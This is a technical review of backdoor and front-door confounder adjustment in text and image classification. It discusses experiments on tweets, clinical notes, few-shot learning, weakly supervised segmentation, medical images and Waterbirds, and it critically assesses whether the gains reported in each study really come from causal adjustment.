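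Adjusting for an unnecessary variable can hurt a classifier's performance. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive while adjusting for both the type of business and the reviewer's gender. The adjustment raised F1 by up to 20% when the association between sentiment and business type shifted, but lowered it slightly when the association between sentiment and gender shifted. The reviews contain few signs of gender, which a classifier could predict with an F1 of only 0.64. The factor δ₁ in the earlier expression for omitted variable bias, β₂δ₁, is therefore close to zero, so there is little bias to remove. Landeiro and Culotta think the extra inputs mainly caused overfitting.

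They also suggest choosing v before any shift occurs by repeating the sampling procedure inside the training set, trying several values of v on the simulated shifts, and picking the one with the highest average F1 minus the standard deviation of F1. On the Twitter location task, this gives v = 10. Someone who expects a large shift can give the standard deviation more weight.

### Errors in the confounder's labels

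All these experiments need a value of b for every training example. In 2017, Landeiro and Culotta studied what happens when some of the values are wrong. They first used a location task in which city and gender were strongly correlated in training but only weakly correlated in testing. With correct gender labels, the adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. (A similar experiment in their 2018 paper found a smaller gain, from 0.78 to 0.82.) They then made some of the gender labels wrong at random, and the classifier became more sensitive to shifts:

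| Wrong gender labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of F1 across shifts | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

The cause is attenuation bias, in which random errors in a variable make its correlations with other variables look weaker than they are. If both genders and both cities are equally common, and a share p of the gender labels is wrong at random, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2p. With p = 0.2, a true correlation of 0.8 looks like 0.48, so the extra input absorbs too little of the reliance on gender.

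In practice the labels would come from a gender classifier trained on other users. Landeiro and Culotta propose a repair called correlation matching:

1. Use cross-validation to estimate V_e, the variance of the gender classifier's errors.
2. Estimate the true correlation as r = r′√(1 + V_e/V_b). Here r′ is the observed correlation, and V_b is the variance of the predicted labels minus V_e.
3. Flip individual gender labels to bring their correlation with the city closer to r, while keeping the labels as probable as possible according to the gender classifier.

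In the example with p = 0.2, V_e is 0.16 and V_b is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The formula multiplies 0.48 by 5/3 and recovers exactly 0.8. In the third step, Landeiro and Culotta want to flip the labels most likely to be wrong, but their published procedure starts with the labels the classifier is most confident about, which seems to do the opposite.

One experiment compared correlation matching with a simpler method that drops users whose gender is uncertain. The table gives the standard deviation of F1 on the location task across shifts in the confounder's influence.

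| F1 of the gender classifier | No repair | Correlation matching | Dropping uncertain users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.101 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.095 |
| 0.519 | 0.071 | 0.092 | 0.094 |

With the best gender classifier, correlation matching raised F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts and did about as well as the adjustment with true gender labels. Once the gender classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, correlation matching did worse than no repair. A likely reason is that, in the balanced case, the formula divides the observed correlation by 1 − 2p, where p is the classifier's error rate. This means multiplying by about 6 when p is 42% and by about 8 when p is 44%, so a small mistake in estimating p produces a large mistake in the correlation.

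The second task was to identify smokers among 4,084 Twitter users, again with gender as the confounder. It was harder, with a best F1 of around 0.75, compared with about 0.9 for location. When the correlation was the same in training and testing, correlation matching and backdoor adjustment with true gender labels both scored about 5 points below the other methods, which is a large loss if the correlation never shifts. Gender may be more useful for prediction when the words reveal less about the label.

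### Clinical notes from two hospitals

Ding and colleagues applied the method to clinical notes in 2023, with the source of the note as the confounder b. A classifier could learn to recognise the source, just as the pneumonia classifier learned to recognise hospitals. The data are 4,405 notes on patients' social history, labelled by whether they document drug abuse. In the notes from the University of Washington, 41% do, compared with 20% in those from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. The gap probably comes more from how the two sets of notes were sampled than from any difference between the patients.

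Ding and colleagues measured the association by dividing MIMIC's rate by Washington's. This ratio was 0.4 in training and ranged from 0 to as much as 10 in testing. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every positive note above every negative one. They compared representing a note as a list of its words with representing it as 384 numbers from Sentence-BERT, a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

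When the ratio rose far above 0.4, the adjusted classifier beat the ordinary one by 0.02 to 0.04 with word lists and by 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT. It did 0.01 to 0.02 worse than the ordinary one with either representation when the ratio fell below 0.4. Sentence-BERT gave the best scores without a shift, but its adjusted classifier's scores fell more as the shift grew. Scaling mattered less than on Twitter. Setting v to 1 or 100 gave results similar to v = 10, but with more variation between runs.

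The direction of the shift matters because it can either strengthen or reverse the association seen in training. A ratio below 0.4 makes drug abuse even more concentrated in the Washington notes than in training, so recognising the hospital helps more than before. A ratio above 1 reverses the association. On Twitter, a difference of more than 0.8 between the correlations always meant a reversal, because neither correlation exceeded 0.8 in size, so it makes sense that the adjustment helped at both ends of the range of differences.

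Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated the experiment with representations from Llama 2, a family of large language models. They also trained with the opposite association, and most of the slopes changed sign, which fits this explanation. The table gives each slope as the change in score per unit of the logarithm of the test ratio, so a value near zero means that the shift hardly matters. The two sources of the hate-speech data are a white-supremacist forum and a collection of texts that annotators wrote.

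| Representation | Drug abuse, ordinary | Drug abuse, adjusted | Hate speech, ordinary | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

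Larger language models were no more robust than smaller ones, and without adjustment Llama 2 was hardly more robust than a word list. Word lists gained the most from the adjustment, but a classifier with a flat slope can still be inaccurate, and on hate speech the word lists scored clearly lower than the language models. Ding and colleagues used v = 10 throughout, although the Llama 2 representations contain between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. If many of those numbers carry information about the source, then by the earlier calculation an extra input of this size should absorb only part of the classifier's reliance on the source.

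These experiments trained only the logistic regression on top of fixed text features. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for neural networks on three datasets, including the drug-abuse notes. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. Average accuracy on the worst group was 57% with both ordinary and group-robust training, 64% when rare combinations of label and source were sampled more often, and 65% when examples of common ones were discarded. The toolkit includes backdoor adjustment, and Tan and colleagues recommend trying it on classifiers that prove sensitive to such shifts, but their main comparison has no result for it.

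### When nobody has observed the confounder

Some confounders, such as hospital and gender, can be recorded. So can the domain a text comes from, which is the confounder in *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2024). Without such a record, one option is to build a substitute from a classifier's own features. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Interventional Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* for reviews that might praise the pizza but criticise the waiters. They trained a first classifier, averaged its features for each class, and gave a second classifier a weighted sum of these averages as an extra input.

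Accuracy on laptop reviews altered to expose such mistakes rose from 63.7% to 67.2%. On restaurant reviews with a stronger base network, it stayed at about 81%. However, the weights were the class probabilities predicted for each review, P(c|x), whereas the backdoor formula uses P(c). Replacing P(c|x) with P(c) is what distinguishes the adjusted formula from ordinary prediction, so the gain is weak evidence for backdoor adjustment.

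Prompting a large language model makes the problem harder. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, study sentences that imply a feeling without naming it, such as "The wait time was endless". In their graph, the confounder is the set of biases that the model absorbed in pretraining. Nobody has a list of its values, so there is nothing to count for P(b) and no way to estimate P(y|x,b). Their method therefore uses front-door adjustment, with the model's written reasoning as the measured variable between question and answer:

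1. The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same question.
2. An encoder turns them into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
3. For a representative chain from each group, the method selects relevant worked examples and queries the model again.
4. It combines the results and returns the answer with the largest estimated effect, which need not be the most frequent one.

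Ren and colleagues report that their prompting method is more accurate than others with three language models. The causal interpretation is doubtful because it assumes that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. It also assumes that the hidden biases do not directly influence the reasoning, but the same model, with the same biases, writes both the reasoning and the answer.

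### What carries over to images

The sampling design works unchanged for images, since it only needs labels for y and b. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used the same idea on ultrasound images of the heart. In one training set for predicting race, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. Race was hard to predict from the images, but as the bias approached 100%, the score for predicting race approached the score for predicting sex.

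Rare combinations of attributes limit the size of a shifted test set. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so a subset with equal numbers of men and women, in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women are blond, could contain at most 400 images. That is enough to detect a gap of forty points but not one of two or three.

The attenuation calculation also applies to images, because it doesn't depend on the input being text. Errors in CelebA's gender labels would also weaken the extra input. If the labels had to be predicted, the attenuation would be milder, because gender classifiers for faces should make fewer errors than the one for tweets.

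But the same clarity makes the adjustment harder. Gender was often uncertain from the tweets, so a classifier could compare men and women who wrote in similar ways. Photographs rarely allow such comparisons because of the lack of overlap described earlier. The word features were also fixed, unlike those of a deep image network.

In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, a model given both brain scans and the confounder predicted much worse than one given only the scans when the training sample was biased. If the model used each patient's recorded confounder value at test time instead of averaging over all values, the association in the training data would have directly affected its predictions. Reweighting the training cases made the sample more balanced but did not improve predictions either.

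## Image studies that build the confounder from learned features

Most image collections have nothing like CelebA's gender labels, so many researchers construct the values of b from a network's own features. Their methods usually follow four steps:

1. Name a confounder, such as the scene around an object.
2. Represent its possible values by a confounder dictionary, a fixed set of vectors. Many dictionaries contain the average features of each class, while others contain clusters, groups of features or learned prototypes.
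3. Combine these vectors with the features of the image.
4. Average over the dictionary, usually with the NWGM, so that one run per image is enough.

*Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023) describes a dictionary of typical contexts, with each entry weighted by its share of the training images. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) uses category averages in a model that combines images and language.

### What is missing without bias labels

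CelebA's gender labels give the value of b for every training image. A dictionary of learned features lists the values b can take but doesn't record which one belongs to which image, so P(y|x,b) can't be learned directly from the training data.

One option is to weight the dictionary entries by P(b) for every image. In the single-run approximation, every image then gets the same average vector p̄. If the last layer is linear, p̄ adds the same constant to a class's score for every image, which the layer could have learned without a dictionary. In a deeper network, p̄ acts like any other fixed parameter. It contains no information about a particular image's background, so it cannot absorb the network's reliance on backgrounds as the gender input absorbed reliance on gender.

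The other option is to weight each entry by how well it matches the image. Suppose a dictionary has two entries, 1 for grass and 0 for snow. Equal weights give every image the value 0.5. Weighting by match might give 0.95 for a penguin on grass and 0.05 for a penguin on snow, so the network receives the background as an extra input. The weights are then P(b|x), as in ordinary prediction. This input can still make a classifier more accurate, but the backdoor formula does not explain the improvement.

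### Interventional Few-Shot Learning

Few-shot learning means learning new classes from very few examples. In the standard test, a classifier gets one or five labelled photographs of each of five new classes, then has to sort other photographs into these classes. It relies on features from a network trained beforehand on many other classes. *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the knowledge from this earlier training as a confounder.

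They had noticed that a larger pre-trained network did better on average than a smaller one, but worse on photographs that differed most from the labelled examples. In their illustration, most of the labelled dogs stand on yellow grass, so the classifier mistakes lions on yellow grass for dogs.

Their graph has four variables: the pre-trained knowledge D, the image features X, a description C of those features in terms of what the network already knows, and the prediction Y. D affects X and C, X affects C, and both X and C affect Y. The backdoor path is X ← D → C → Y, and the adjustment is

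P(y|do(x)) = Σ_d P(y | x, d, C = g(x,d)) P(d)

where g is a function that the designer chooses. Yue and colleagues offer two ways to fill in the formula:

- **Feature-wise adjustment** divides the list of features into n equal groups and averages one prediction per group: (1/n) Σ_i P(y|[x]_i). Here [x]_i contains the features in group i that are active in the image, meaning larger than 0.001 in size. With 512 features and n = 8, each group has 64.
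- **Class-wise adjustment** uses a dictionary of the average features x̄_i of the m pre-training classes. It multiplies each average by P(a_i|x), the pre-trained network's probability that the image belongs to class a_i, and joins the result to the image features: (1/m) Σ_i P(y | x ⊕ P(a_i|x)x̄_i), where ⊕ means joining two lists. The NWGM reduces this to a single run with the extra input (1/m) Σ_i P(a_i|x)x̄_i.

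The full method applies both. Yue and colleagues added it to eight existing methods, one of them in two versions, and tested each on 2,000 tasks per setting. They used miniImageNet (100 classes), tieredImageNet (608 classes) and CUB (200 bird species). For CUB, they tested networks trained on miniImageNet. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over four settings that pair each of two pre-trained networks with one or five examples per class.

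| Existing method | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Cosine classifier | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Nearest class average | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| MAML (learns good starting weights) | 4.6 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| LEO (generates classifier weights) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| MTL (rescales the pre-trained layers) | 2.3 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Matching networks (learn a distance) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
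| SIB, using all test photographs together | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| SIB, one test photograph at a time | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

For the first three methods, the average gain on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet was 3.58 points with one example per class and 1.15 with five. The 95% confidence intervals are mostly about ±0.5 points or narrower, so chance does not explain the overall improvement.

The largest gains partly reflect a weak baseline. With five examples per class and the smaller network, the adjustment raised MAML from 74.0% to 81.0% on tieredImageNet, but a plain linear classifier on the same pre-trained features also scored 81.0% without adjustment. On miniImageNet, the adjusted MAML and the unadjusted linear classifier both scored 76.4%.

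### Is pre-trained knowledge a confounder?

The graph contains a backdoor path, but it is hard to see how D could confound anything. In any one experiment, the same pre-trained network processes every image, so D has only one value, and a variable that never changes cannot make two others correlate. The feature groups and old classes are parts of that one network rather than values that D takes in different images, so a probability such as P(d) = 1/8 does not measure how often anything occurs.

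The link between dogs and yellow grass looks more like a coincidence in a small sample than confounding. A few photographs happen to share a background, and more photographs would usually break the pattern, whereas confounding does not go away with more data. The larger gains with one example per class therefore fit coincidence at least as well as they fit the causal explanation.

Yue and colleagues argue that learning from many examples approximates P(y|do(x)), and that their method imitates this. They treat each training sample's ID number as an instrument, a variable that affects Y only through X and is unrelated to the confounder. With many samples, they say, the number determines the features but cannot be inferred from them. The instrument fails with one sample per class, because the number can then be inferred from the features. However, a sample's number identifies the whole photograph,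 including background such as grass. CelebA is also a counterexample, because the hair-colour network still misclassified most blond men despite the large training set.

The class-wise weights raise the problem of using P(b|x) in place of the prior P(b), even though the prior is formally uniform. Up to the constant 1/m, the extra input is the average of the dictionary weighted by P(a_i|x). If the old network misclassifies a lion as a dog, the extra input points towards the average dog feature. Yue and colleagues can reply that P(a_i|x) belongs to C, which their graph allows to depend on the image, but the classifier still receives more of the old network's prediction when the aim was to reduce that network's influence.

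Feature-wise adjustment has a simpler explanation as the random subspace method, a standard ensemble technique that averages classifiers trained on different parts of the features. The groups are consecutive blocks in the feature list, but the order of that list has no meaning in a trained network, so the groups are effectively random. In the tieredImageNet example, this step alone took MAML from 74.0% to 80.2%, most of the way to 81.0%. Each classifier also sees only an eighth of the features, whereas P(y|x,d) should condition on the whole image and the stratum.

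Ensembling does not explain all of the gain. For the linear classifier with the larger network and one example per class on miniImageNet, the feature-wise step added only 0.15 points, the class-wise step added 1.46, and the two together added 3.43, so the extra input clearly matters here. A useful comparison would give the classifier the old network's class probabilities directly, without the dictionary or the causal formula, but Yue and colleagues report no such test. They also used half the learning rate for their own method in several comparisons, which may account for a little of the gain.

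They also measured how much the classifier relied on the object itself, by highlighting the pixels that most influenced each prediction and calculating the share that lay inside a box around the object. With the smaller network and one example per class on miniImageNet, the adjustment raised this share for the linear classifier from 25.2% to 26.7%. With the larger network, the share rose from 24.7% to 25.0%, which is within the margin of error, while accuracy rose by 3.4 points. Most of that accuracy gain must have come from something other than greater reliance on the object.

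Yue and colleagues also found gains at every level of similarity between the test photographs and the labelled examples. They see this as support for the method. But if the adjustment only removed a misleading cue, it should help where the cue misleads and hurt where the cue is right, as in the hair-colour example. Gains at every level suggest instead that the classifier is better in general.

### Context adjustment for segmentation

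Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Drawing the outlines by hand takes a lot of work, so weakly supervised methods learn from image labels such as "horse" and "person". They train an image classifier, find the regions it relies on, expand these into rough masks, and use the masks to train a segmentation network. If most horses in the training images have riders, the classifier may treat the rider as part of the horse.

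Zhang and colleagues developed CONTA, short for context adjustment, to correct this in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. The confounder C is the typical arrangement of objects in a scene. Nobody has recorded it, so CONTA builds a dictionary in repeated rounds:

1. Train the image classifier on the image features together with a context map M, which is empty in the first round.
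2. Turn the regions it relies on into rough masks, and train the segmentation network on them.
3. Average the predicted masks of all the images in each class. These averages are the dictionary entries c_i.
4. Compute a new context map for each image, M = Σ_i α_i c_i P(c_i), and return to the first step.

The prior P(c_i) is 1/n for every entry, so the factors α_i alone determine the mixture. They measure how similar each entry is to the image's own predicted mask, and a softmax makes them add up to one. A picture that looks like a typical horse scene gets a context map of a typical horse scene, so the entries are again weighted by P(b|x).

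Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure as an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for data with missing values. It estimates the missing context given the image, which also leads to P(c|x) rather than P(c). They say this guarantees convergence, but the algorithm can still converge to poor masks. The score rose from 65.0 to 66.1 over the first three rounds and fell to 65.5 in the fourth.

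The graph has a backdoor path, X ← C → M → Y, where Y is the set of image labels. It also has an arrow from X to M, because the context map M describes the particular image. Averaging over C blocks the backdoor path but leaves X → M → Y open, the same problem as in *CouCE*.

CONTA improved segmentation. Scores here are mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. On the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 object classes and a background class, CONTA raised the scores of four existing methods by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The best of them, SEAM, rose from 64.3 to 66.1, while a network trained on hand-drawn masks scored 80.8. On separate test images, SEAM with CONTA scored 66.7, one point above SEAM's published result. The gains on the larger MS-COCO dataset were around one point.

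One control tests whether any extra mask would help. When Zhang and colleagues gave the classifier each image's own predicted mask in place of M, the score was 64.0, slightly below SEAM alone. So the class averages contribute something, perhaps by smoothing out errors in individual masks or showing the typical shape of an object. The ablations in the main text do not include random masks or the context map that the formula with P(c) would give, which is the same for every image.

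Zhang and colleagues defend the arrow from image to label by arguing that labels cause images only when the labels are as simple as handwritten digits. They concede a more basic limitation, that approximating an unobserved context confounder is ill-posed, and cite the work on multiple causes that also proved the overlap result discussed earlier.

### Causal attention and over-adjustment

A poorly chosen set of confounder values can remove information that the task needs. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts with datasets that record the context of each image. Researchers can group the images by context and train a classifier to rely only on features that predict the label in the same way in every group. Because some animals never appear in some contexts, such as fish in the sky, researchers merge contexts into larger groups that each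 contain every class.

The merged parts can differ in more than background. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, all the birds photographed in the sky have their wings spread, so open wings are a good sign of a bird in the part with sky but a poor one in the part with birds on the ground. Training that keeps only stable features discards the wings along with the sky. Wang and colleagues call this over-adjustment.

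They express it with a mediator M, such as the wings, through which the image affects the label. If the parts capture only the context s, they write the adjustment as

Σ_s Σ_m P(y|x,s,m) P(m|x) P(s)

If the parts mix context and wings, adjusting for them also adjusts for a descendant of the image, because the wings help to define the parts. P(m|x,s) also replaces P(m|x), but this isn't an error in itself, since the law of total probability requires P(m|x,s) whenever context affects the mediator. The practical conclusion is still right, and it applies to every confounder dictionary; for example, average features of the class "bird" contain wings as well as sky.

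Wang and colleagues' own method, CaaM, needs no context labels:

1. An attention module divides the features of each image into two complementary portions, one intended for the object and one for the context.
2. The network learns to predict the label from the object portion in a way that holds in every part of the training data. It also learns to predict the label from the context portion, without this restriction.
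3. The method redraws the division of the training data so that the context portion's predictions become as unstable across the parts as possible.
4. After several rounds, the final classifier uses only the object portion.

CaaM uses the backdoor formula to motivate its training, but doesn't compute predictions with it, because it never averages over the parts at test time. The division into parts also violates the backdoor criterion, because step 3 uses both the features and the labels of the training images. Membership in a part is therefore a common effect of image and label, and conditioning on it can create new associations.

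The tests are harder than those of most dictionary methods because the contexts change between training and testing. In the NICO dataset's animal pictures, seven of the ten contexts for each animal appear in training and the other three appear only in testing. The next table gives accuracy on NICO and on two versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, and its scores here are averages over groups of images with different textures. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers misclassify. All the methods use a ResNet-18.

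| Method | NICO | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.6% | 94.4% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary attention | 42.5% | 94.1% | 34.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given contexts | 41.5% | 94.4% | 33.5% |
| Mixup, which blends training images | 41.5% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| CaaM, given contexts | 45.8% | 95.0% | 35.6% |
| CaaM, own division | 46.6% | 95.8% | 38.6% |

CaaM did slightly better when it divided the training images itself than when it used the annotated contexts. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that annotated contexts cause over-adjustment. It could also mean that redrawing the parts focuses training on difficult images, which can help whether or not the parts correspond to contexts. CaaM improved on ordinary attention more in rare contexts than in frequent ones, as expected if it reduces the network's reliance on context. It also directed more attention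 to the object. On ImageNet-9, 78.4% of the attended area lay inside the box around the object, compared with 69.7% for ordinary attention.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Medical images are an obvious use for these methods because hospital markings and devices can act as shortcuts. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, divide the features of an X-ray into a causal part and a confounding part, such as letters printed on the image. During training they add the confounding part of one image to the causal part of another and require the diagnosis to stay correct.

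In their graph, the original image D produces both parts, X and the confounding part C, and both affect the prediction Y. The backdoor path is X ← D → C → Y. The arrow from C to Y represents the classifier's use of C, not how doctors assigned the labels. If the two parts were cleanly separated, the designer could block this path by leaving C out of the classifier.

It is also doubtful that C contains the shortcuts. Nie and colleagues train a classifier on C to give every disease equal probability. If C carries no information about disease, it cannot contain a shortcut. The training may not remove that information, though, because the classifier can do this by ignoring its input. Either way, adding these features to other images may act mainly as random noise, which often makes networks more robust.

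The method reached a mean AUC of 0.857 on the NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset, which has 112,120 images and 14 diseases. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it. The best of the four earlier methods compared scored 0.850, which is inside the new method's 95% confidence interval of 0.849 to 0.864. That earlier method did better than the new one on nodules and pleural thickening.

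An ablation gives a clearer sign that the causal module helps. Adding it raised the mean AUC from 0.812 to 0.833 in the basic network, and from 0.824 to 0.857 in a network with improved feature extraction. But Nie and colleagues tested on the dataset's official split, not on images from new hospitals. A network can score better on such a test by recognising the hospital, as with the earlier pneumonia classifier.

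*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* introduces CausalProto, a similar method for skin images. One encoder extracts signs of disease and another extracts artefacts, and training penalizes information shared between the two. CausalProto learns 50 artefact prototypes, combines each with the image's disease features to make a prediction, and averages the 50 predictions.

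Each prototype has a weight of 1/50 for every image, so the weights do not reintroduce P(b|x). The paper describes the average as a normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM), but its formula averages the probabilities after the softmax, which gives the arithmetic mean used in the backdoor formula. Equal weights still assume that all 50 prototypes are equally common, and there is no record of which training images match which prototypes.

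The causal graph is less convincing. Besides the forward path discussed earlier, the paper includes a real backdoor path, Y ← S → X, where S represents the artefacts. But it attributes this path to selection bias in clinical data, which the backdoor formula cannot correct.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct diagnoses in each class averaged across classes, over five runs. HAM10000 has 10,015 images, ISIC 2019 has about 25,000, and PAD-UFES-20 has 2,298 smartphone photographs. CausalVAE is the strongest of the competing methods overall.

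| Method | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 73.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Group-robust training | 76.0% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| CausalVAE | 76.4% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| CausalProto without averaging | 77.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| CausalProto | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

The averaging step adds 3.5 to 4 points, more than the variation between runs. It hardly changes how consistently the disease prototypes match their classes (0.81 without it and 0.82 with it on HAM10000), so it probably doesn't make the disease features cleaner. Averaging 50 predictions could help simply by acting as an ensemble, but no ablation tests this by substituting random prototypes. The experiments also don't vary how often artefacts occur with each diagnosis, which would show whether the classifier had stopped using artefacts.

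### Random dictionaries and random divisions

Replacing the dictionary with random vectors is a control that keeps the extra parameters and the averaging but removes whatever the dictionary represents. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran this control in *In Pursuit of Causal Label Correlations for Multi-label Image Recognition*. Their task is to name every object in a picture, and the shortcut is that some objects usually appear together. A network trained on many pictures of people, dogs and cats together may report a cat whenever a picture shows a person with a dog.

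The dictionary contains 80 cluster centres, computed from the features of all regions in the training images. The network adds each centre in turn to the features of the objects in an image, scores every label, and averages the scores over the centres with weights P(c). These weights do not depend on the image, so the method follows the backdoor formula more closely than CONTA or the class-wise adjustment does.

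Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test by randomly assigning the training images to parts. The results for COCO-Stuff, Chen and colleagues' main dataset, are mean average precision, and those for NICO are accuracy.

| Test | Without the causal module | Random version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff, all labels | 56.8 | 56.1 | 60.6 |
| COCO-Stuff, objects without their usual companions | 22.1 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
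| COCO-Stuff, objects with their usual companions | 67.0 | 66.3 | 69.6 |
| NICO, CaaM on ResNet-18 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 46.6 |
| NICO, CaaM on a vision transformer | 35.6 | 36.2 | 37.6 |

These controls are the best evidence that such methods do more than add parameters or average over an ensemble. Random vectors gave no improvement on COCO-Stuff, and a random division produced only about a fifth of CaaM's gain on ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues' method also helped most with objects that appeared without their usual companions, as expected if it weakens the reliance on context. It also raised accuracy when they trained on one collection and tested on another, from 81.1 to 83.2 in one direction and from 77.1 to 80.2 in the other.

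The controls do not show that the dictionary represents a confounder, because several kinds of informative vectors seem to work about equally well. Cluster centres scored 60.6 on all labels. Chen and colleagues also tried features from early in training, which scored 60.1, and features of the labelled objects themselves, which scored 60.3. Centres computed by a very different network, BEIT3-Large, scored 60.5, although its features need not correspond to those of the classifier. The vectors may serve as templates that the network compares with the objects in a picture.

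Replacing the cluster centres with a dictionary of freely trainable vectors would help to separate these explanations. If the trainable vectors worked as well, the causal account would add little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell what their cluster centres represent, and that the centres depend on the dataset. The clusters cover every region of the training images, so some presumably represent the objects to be recognised rather than the scenes around them.

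### Criticism and alternatives

Dedicated critiques of confounder dictionaries are hard to find, but several researchers express doubts in passing. Yang and colleagues also treat pre-training data as a confounder, but consider backdoor adjustment inapplicable because the data are often too large to access and stratify. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023), a survey, recommends backdoor adjustment when the confounder is available and front-door adjustment when it is not. By that rule, most methods in this section should have used front-door adjustment.

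In *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods learn the confounder as a hidden variable and attribute it to the background, and so neglect confusion between objects that look alike or appear together. Their method, EMCM, finds clusters in the visual features and uses the class labels to separate the factors that identify a class from those that point to classes it could be confused with.

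EMCM then strengthens the identifying factors with a front-door intervention and corrects the context features by estimating a direct effect. Wu and colleagues report that it beat earlier causal methods on every measure in two datasets. Because EMCM does not use backdoor adjustment, its success would not support the dictionary methods. It also learns its confounders from images and class labels alone, so there is still no independent record of which confounder each image contains.

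## Image experiments that average over other images instead of a bias label

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, use the training images in place of a confounder dictionary. Their method, which needs no bias labels, combines a test image with patches from randomly drawn training images, makes a prediction for each combination and averages the results.

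### What carries over to a new setting

Their running example is Waterbirds. Its training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*). About 95% of the birds of each kind therefore appear against their usual background.

The causal graph has an image X, a label Y and two unobserved causes. U stands for the concepts behind the image, such as flippers and wings, and N for nuisances such as the background.

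- U → X and U → Y
- N → X
- X → Y, because annotators label what they see
- S → X, where S marks the setting (training or new)

Only the way pictures come about differs between settings. The annotators' rule and the frequency of the concepts stay the same. Mao and colleagues derive three propositions:

1. P(y|x) does not carry over to the new setting. The image is a collider for S and U, so once the image is known, the setting and the label become associated. (Strictly, the graph shows only that P(y|x) may change.)
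2. P(y|do(x)) does carry over. Intervening on the image erases every arrow into X, including the one from S.
3. Images and labels alone do not identify P(y|do(x)), so even unlimited data would leave it open.

An invented example shows why the third proposition holds. Suppose half of all pictures show webbed feet, and exactly these have the label "waterbird". If the annotators looked at the feet, editing webbed feet into a picture raises the probability of "waterbird" to 1. If they copied the species from the photographer's notes, the same edit leaves the probability at 0.5. Both labeling processes produce the same data. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) found the same problem in trained image generators. Among models that reconstructed the observed images about equally well, estimates of one interventional probability ranged from 0.385 to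 0.506, while the reference value was 0.463.

The second proposition depends on how frequent the concepts are, since P(y|do(x)) = Σ_u P(y|x,u)P(u) changes when P(u) does. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that settings often differ because P(u) differs. They prove that good prediction then requires learning relationships specific to each setting as well as the stable ones. They propose that this explains why ordinary training often performs as well as methods designed for new settings, though their real-world evidence comes from tabular data.

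A stable probability can also be a poor basis for prediction. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a label with ten direct causes and one hidden cause. One feature copies the hidden cause but becomes very noisy in the new setting, and another is an effect of the label. The table gives error rates.

| Features used | First training setting | Second training setting | New setting |
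|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes and the copy of the hidden cause | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Direct causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Consequence of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

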